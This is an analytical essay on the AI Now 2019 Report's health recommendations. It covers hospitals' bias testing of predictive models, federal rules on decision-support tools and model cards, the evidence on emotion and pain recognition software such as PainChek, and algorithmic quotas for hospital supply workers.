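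### How many hospitals test for bias

A hospital that checked only whether Optum's program predicted cost accurately would have approved it. To find the fault, the hospital would have had to compare the scores with patients' health, separately by race. In a 2025 Health Affairs study, Paige Nong and colleagues measured how often hospitals test their own predictive models.

A 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association found that 65 per cent of US hospitals used predictive models. According to MedTech Dive, 1,696 hospitals reported using them. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Hospitals described their own practice, so a "test for bias" could mean anything from a full audit to a brief check.

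Hospitals still commonly use predictive models to choose patients for extra care. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, 79 per cent of hospitals with predictive models used them to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Hospitals were less likely to evaluate these models than the ones they used in clinical care. The Optum study suggests that this is a mistake, because a program can determine which patients get a nurse's help even if it doesn't diagnose them.

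Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to evaluate the models they used. But 79 per cent of the hospitals with models used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. A small hospital may therefore rely on a vendor's model without having anyone on staff who can check it.

### Federal rules in late 2026

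After the AI Now 2019 Report, the federal government issued two rules relevant to this problem, one about discrimination and one about disclosure. It is now dropping the disclosure requirements.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the term covers risk assessment and screening software as well as simple formulas. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These requirements took effect on 1 May 2025, according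 to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. A federal court later struck down the gender-identity provisions of the wider rule, but HHS (2026) announced in June that the rule's core protections remained in force.

The duty to identify tools fits the Optum case poorly. The program did not use race, and its bias came from the outcome it was designed to predict. A hospital would still have had to identify the program, but only because it used age and sex. The general ban on discrimination covers such a program more directly, though a hospital has to discover the bias before it can correct it.

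The disclosure rule could have helped with that. HHS (2023) finalised it in December 2023 as HTI-1. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, and this set of information is often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes how it includes the tool's purpose, training data, known risks and how its developer tested it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

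A new rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements. HHS published it on 28 October 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives its main effective date as 28 December, so the old requirements still applied in early December. HHS had proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health record software. The final rule removes only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the model card requirement.

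The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed dropping the cards, which the California Department of Justice (2026) called "a step backwards for accountability". Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, and this seems the better argument. A purchasing committee can use a page on training data to ask why a program meant to find sick people was trained on their medical costs, even if a doctor with a patient waiting has little use for it.

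Disclosure alone would not have been enough. The industry's use of cost was already known in 2019, and hospitals still bought the programs. But without the cards, a hospital has less information to help it meet its duty under Section 1557, and the FDA does not review many of these tools as medical devices. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small one that depends on its record vendor may have to accept what the vendor offers.

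## Emotion recognition, monitored hospital workers and the calls for bans

Better testing and disclosure could help with programs like Optum's. The AI Now 2019 Report is stricter about affect recognition, and its first recommendation is to ban the technology from important decisions. Its examples are hiring, the price of insurance, students' performance at school and "patient pain assessments". Pain is the only clinical example and the hardest to judge, because some of the patients cannot speak.

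### From regulation to a ban

AI Now had asked for less a year earlier, in its 2018 report. Whittaker and colleagues called for "stringent regulation" of both facial recognition and affect recognition. They wanted national laws with strong oversight and clear limits, and a right for communities to refuse the technology. Their list of dangerous places to use affect recognition named hiring, insurance, education and policing, but did not include medicine.

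In 2019 Crawford and colleagues called for a ban on affect recognition. For facial recognition, they recommended a moratorium in sensitive settings such as surveillance, policing, education and employment, until researchers have studied the risks and adequate rules are in place (recommendation 2). They did not call for a general halt to clinical AI. Hospitals could keep using a diagnostic program, but it would need an impact assessment and patients' consent for its data.

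A ban with no end point needs a stronger justification than a moratorium, which leaves open the possibility that better law will make a technology acceptable. The justification for banning affect recognition was that the software cannot do what its sellers promise. Whittaker and colleagues had made that claim in 2018, comparing the technology to phrenology and physiognomy, the practices of judging character from the skull and the face, and by December 2019 AI Now had better evidence for it.

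### What studies of faces found

Most of that evidence came from a review of more than a thousand studies, which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published in July 2019. They asked whether an observer can infer an emotion from a facial movement. An observer can do so only if people usually make the movement when they feel the emotion, seldom make it otherwise, and do both across cultures and situations. The familiar expressions fell short of all three conditions. For example, angry people scowled less than a third of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating.

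Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, calls the review widely cited and describes 2019 as an apparent turning point in the use of emotion-recognition AI. Barrett and her colleagues studied people and did not test products, but their finding still applies to products, because a program that detects every scowl correctly will be wrong about anger whenever the scowl means something else.

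Lauren Rhue, a business researcher, tested the Chinese program Face++ and Microsoft's Face API on 400 photographs of professional basketball players. On average, Face++ scored Black players as about twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's program scored them as about three times as contemptuous. Black and white players with similar smiles still got different scores. The test covered one set of portraits, and it cannot show which scores were right because nobody had recorded what the players felt. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for scores to differ by race when the smiles are similar.

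### How software scores pain

The AI Now 2019 Report cites only one trade article for its mention of pain, Smith's *Facial Recognition Enters into Healthcare*. Smith, who managed health records at a hospital group, gives the subject one sentence and cites no study. A much larger research literature already existed, which Prkachin and Hammal (2021) review in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*.

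The research builds on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It describes any expression using a set of 44 small movements, and a trained observer grades the strength of most of them from 0 to 5. Ekman also proposed that a few basic emotions each have their own universal expression, and AI Now criticized that theory. The coding system doesn't depend on the theory, because it records only muscle movements.

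A review of 37 studies found that a few of these movements distinguish people in pain from people who are not. People in pain lower the brow, tighten the muscles around the eyes, wrinkle the nose or raise the upper lip, and open the mouth. In clinical pain they also close their eyes. The pattern was the same in people with and without cognitive impairment, and newborn babies show a similar one. Researchers often combine most of these movements into a single score, the Prkachin Solomon Pain Index (PSPI):

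PSPI = brow lowering + eye tightening + (nose wrinkling or lip raising, whichever is stronger) + eye closure

The first three terms run from 0 to 5 and eye closure counts as 0 or 1, so the maximum is 16.

An observer needs roughly 100 minutes to code one minute of video, which is impractical on a ward. Software instead tracks points around the eyes, brows and mouth, and learns from videos that experts have already coded which patterns go with a high score. One early program caught 82 per cent of the video frames that showed pain but also flagged 30 per cent of those that did not. A more recent one, tested on older people with dementia, would rank a random frame with pain above a random frame without it about 86 per cent of the time. In both cases "pain" meant the experts' score for the face, so the figures measure how well software can replace a human coder but not how well a face reveals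 pain.

The training data were also limited. About 41 per cent of the work published by 2019 had used the most popular collection, which contains videos of only 25 people, all with shoulder pain. Related research suggests that such programs keep improving until they have been trained on data from about 60 people. Prkachin and Hammal think automated scoring is feasible but see a "risk of overpromising", particularly now that companies sell it.

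### What trials of PainChek found

PainChek, an Australian app for people who cannot describe their pain, is one such product. It scans the patient's face for three seconds and looks for nine movements. A nurse or carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the patient's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign counts for one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild, 12 to 15 moderate, and 16 or more severe. The observer's answers alone can bring the total to "severe", but the face scan can add at most nine points, which is only enough for "mild".

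Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff tested the PainChek app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals (*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, 2025). Two researchers scored patients independently, at rest and after a movement such as getting from bed to chair. Their total scores correlated at 0.71 at rest and 0.82 after movement, where 1 is a perfect match. PainChek's correlation with PAINAD, an established checklist for observers, was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. Sampson and colleagues conclude that the app is valid and reliable in this setting.

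Their figures also give some reason for caution. The app found pain much less often than two older checklists did.

| Scale | Pain found at rest | Pain found after movement |
|---|---|---|
| PainChek | 14% | 33% |
| PAINAD | 40% | 51% |
| Abbey Pain Scale | 43% | not measured |

PainChek's threshold may be too high for hospital patients, or the older checklists may count other distress as pain. The study cannot show which, because it compared observers' scales with each other and not with patients' own reports. When patients were at rest, the two researchers chose the same pain category 78 per cent of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because so many patients scored "none". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.15, though another such measure, which is less distorted when most scores fall in one category, was 0.76.

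*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), an American trial, compared the app with the Abbey scale in 103 nursing-home residents. Two raters each used one tool without knowing the other's result. They agreed on 93 per cent of "no pain" cases, 69 per cent of mild ones and 75 per cent of moderate ones. Two of the five authors work for PainChek. The London results are for the whole 42-point scale, so they don't show whether the AI adds anything to the 33 questions. They also don't show whether patients get better pain relief.

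In October 2025 the FDA (2025) placed PainChek Adult in Class II, its middle category of risk, as a prescription device. The agency's description, reproduced in Innolitics' *Pain Assessment Software In Non-Communicative Adults*, limits the app to nursing-home patients with moderate to severe dementia who cannot communicate their pain. It is meant to assist a professional's assessment, not to be used alone. The description does not cover hospital patients like those in London. Regulators in Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore had cleared the app earlier.

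### Whether the case against emotion recognition covers pain

The evidence on emotions applies only partly to pain. Barrett's first condition was that people usually make the expression when they have the feeling, and the evidence for this looks better for pain than for anger. Her second condition, that people seldom make the expression without the feeling, is less certain for pain, because a lowered brow and tight eyes can also mean anger or effort. One program distinguished pain from six emotions and a neutral face about 85 per cent of the time, but the people showing the emotions were posing.

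Most programs have also learned from a single kind of pain, so they may not work on other kinds or on all patients. If a program can misread Black players' smiles, as Rhue found, another could misread Black patients' pain. The London study included 14 Black patients, too few for a useful comparison.

The alternatives to the software also differ. An employer can ask a job applicant questions, but a nurse looking after someone with advanced dementia already has to judge pain from the face, voice and posture, and hospital staff often miss it. Under a ban, the nurse would still have to guess, without the software's help. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes software under development at the University of Virginia to detect and classify pain from the face, especially in patients who cannot report it.

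The recommendation is right for patients who can speak. The International Association for the Study of Pain holds that clinicians should respect a person's report of pain. Smith proposes face scans to manage "chronic pain and medication usage". A clinic that worked this way could refuse painkillers to someone who reports severe pain but has learned to keep a straight face. The FDA's restriction to patients who cannot communicate is a better rule than a complete ban, if nursing homes follow it.

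### The companies' replies and what followed

Charles Nduka, founder of Emteq, a British firm that was building emotion detection into virtual-reality headsets, took a similar view. He told BBC News, in *Emotion-detecting tech should be restricted by law*, that a frown may only mean the sun is in someone's eyes, and that a camera trained on the face misses this context. He accepted the need for regulation but asked lawmakers to spare medical work, so that they did not "throw out the baby with the bathwater".

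The firms the AI Now 2019 Report criticised were more defensive. HireVue, which sold software to score video job interviews, replied that its technology helped remove "very significant human bias" from hiring. That doesn't answer the objection, since a program can treat every applicant alike and still measure something irrelevant to the job. Oxygen Forensics, which offered emotion detection to police, said it gave investigators additional insight. Amazon had already conceded much of the scientific point in its instructions to developers, where it describes its emotion labels as a judgement of how a face looks and says developers should not treat them as the person's internal state.

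Cogito, which analyses callers' voices for call centres, conceded more than HireVue did. Its chief executive, Joshua Feast, said the industry needed more proof before such software made decisions automatically, and that for now the software should inform a human. But human review is a weak safeguard if people tend to accept the score, as the doctors in the Optum study mostly did.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center had already complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission when the report came out, as Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition* noted. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because this added little to what it could learn from their words, which it continued to score. Microsoft withdrew emotion detection from its Face API in 2022 and acknowledged that scientists do not agree on what "emotions"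 are. AI Now's criticism may have contributed to these decisions, but other critics were making the same points.

The European Union's AI Act came closest to recommendation 1. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital may not use such software to check whether its nurses seem cheerful. The European Commission interprets the medical exception as covering treatment with approved devices but not general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout. Outside work and education, the act mostly regulates emotion recognition as a high-risk use instead of banning it.

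Pain scoring doesn't need the exception, because the act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from its definition of emotion. European lawmakers therefore made the distinction that Nduka had asked for and that is missing from recommendation 1.

### The supply room in Philadelphia

The report also raises concerns about how software affects hospital workers. One of its examples of algorithmic management comes from the basement of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where employees of a contractor, Canon Business Process Services, unpacked, shelved and picked supplies such as nappies, IV bags and baby formula. The Philadelphia Inquirer originally reported the case in *In the basement of CHOP, warehouse workers say they’re held to impossible* (2019).

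The workers had to handle 250 "lines" in a shift, a line being one type of item in an order, and finish a pallet in an hour and a half. As a group, they also had to meet a productivity rate of 1.2. The previous year's target of 1.5 had been easier, so a lower rate was evidently harder to meet. Nobody had explained to them how Canon arrived at the rate, and they could not see it while they worked. Workers said that a holiday, a new colleague or the wrong number of staff could keep them from meeting it, and that supervisors wrote them up when they missed it.

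One 23-year-old worker received his first write-up within a month of starting, although his supervisor had promised to be patient while he learned where hundreds of items belonged. He gave up his two 15-minute breaks to keep pace. Each reprimand took him off the line and put him further behind. Canon dismissed him after six months for what supervisors called unexcused absences.

Canon said it would look into the situation and that it "deeply respects and values" its employees. The hospital did not comment. Fred Landgraf, a specialist in hospital supply chains, defended the general trend towards such targets as a form of better management, provided that managers adjust staffing when demand rises. He said the usual standard had risen from 20 lines an hour to 40. If a shift lasted eight hours, 250 lines would be about 31 an hour, within that range. The workers' stronger complaint was about the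 rate they could not see or check.

The AI Now 2019 Report calls the workers' target an "opaque algorithmic rate". There is good evidence that the target was opaque, but the only evidence that it was algorithmic is a former supervisor's statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer that the number was "computer-generated". An ordinary spreadsheet could have produced it. The case shows how a hidden target can harm workers, but it is not evidence about AI.

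### The right to contest

Besides the right to contest such systems, recommendation 6 calls for safe, fair and predictable standards agreed collectively by workers, and for companies to let them organise without retaliation. The Inquirer's article contains a good argument for this. The delivery company UPS used sensors to track its drivers' stops, reversing speeds and seat belts, but could not dismiss drivers based on that data because their union had negotiated a contract that prevented it.

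Subcontracting makes such a right harder to use. When one Canon employee took a complaint to the city's human relations commission, a Canon director replied that the employee had failed to meet the hospital's performance metrics, not Canon's. A right to contest the rate would have helped him little if it applied only to his employer. California has since passed a law, in force from 2022, that entitles workers in large warehouses to a written description of their quotas and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks. It would have addressed two of the Philadelphia workers' complaints, but it does not apply in Pennsylvania.

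Vice covered recommendation 6 sympathetically and wrote mostly about Amazon warehouses and gig workers whose pay had fallen. It mentioned the Philadelphia storeroom in one sentence, as one of several workplaces said to rely on AI systems, which goes further than the original reporting. It also quoted Whittaker's complaint that corporate secrecy makes these systems hard to study.

The press paid little attention to the health section. The BBC's article was about affect recognition, and medicine came up only in Crawford's passing reference to pain and in Nduka's request. The Next Web wrote about surveillance and about emotion detection in job interviews and on production floors. The MacArthur Foundation, which funded AI Now, singled out hiring in its short summary and did not mention health. KHIT Blog was an exception and reprinted section 2.6. Reporters probably passed over the health section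 because its main cases, Project Nightingale and the Optum study, were no longer news, while the proposed ban was new and named companies they could call.

### AI Now's health work in 2026

The AI Now Institute now has a separate health programme, which studies nurses' experience, regulation and the business of medical AI. The 2019 report called for listening to nurses and carers but relied mostly on doctors and ethicists. The programme works directly with health workers and their unions, which AI Now describes as a new method for the institute. It plans to study charting tools from Epic, the scheduling software of the hospital chain HCA, and Oxevision, a patient monitoring system.

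Its first publication, *Uber for Nursing Part II*, examines apps that hire out nurses by the shift. It finds that these platforms encourage nurses to bid against one another for wages, and that their software adjusts pay to demand, rates performance automatically and sets "surveillance wages", meaning pay based on data about the individual worker. It also finds that efforts to exempt the platforms from health care staffing rules have appeared in nearly half of US states since 2022. Katie Wells, who now works on AI Now's programme, co-wrote an earlier Roosevelt Institute report that drew on interviews with 29 gig nurses and nursing assistants. Some described arriving at unfamiliar facilities with no orientation.

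Interviews like these cannot show whether patients come to harm. AI Now argues that they do, but the firmest figures in its introduction to the programme are not about software. One of them, a 25 per cent rise in hospital-acquired complications after private equity firms buy hospitals, is evidence about ownership.

Gig nurses are also less able than the Philadelphia pickers to use the remedy in recommendation 6. Many platforms treat them as independent contractors, and American labour law does not protect contractors' right to form a union.
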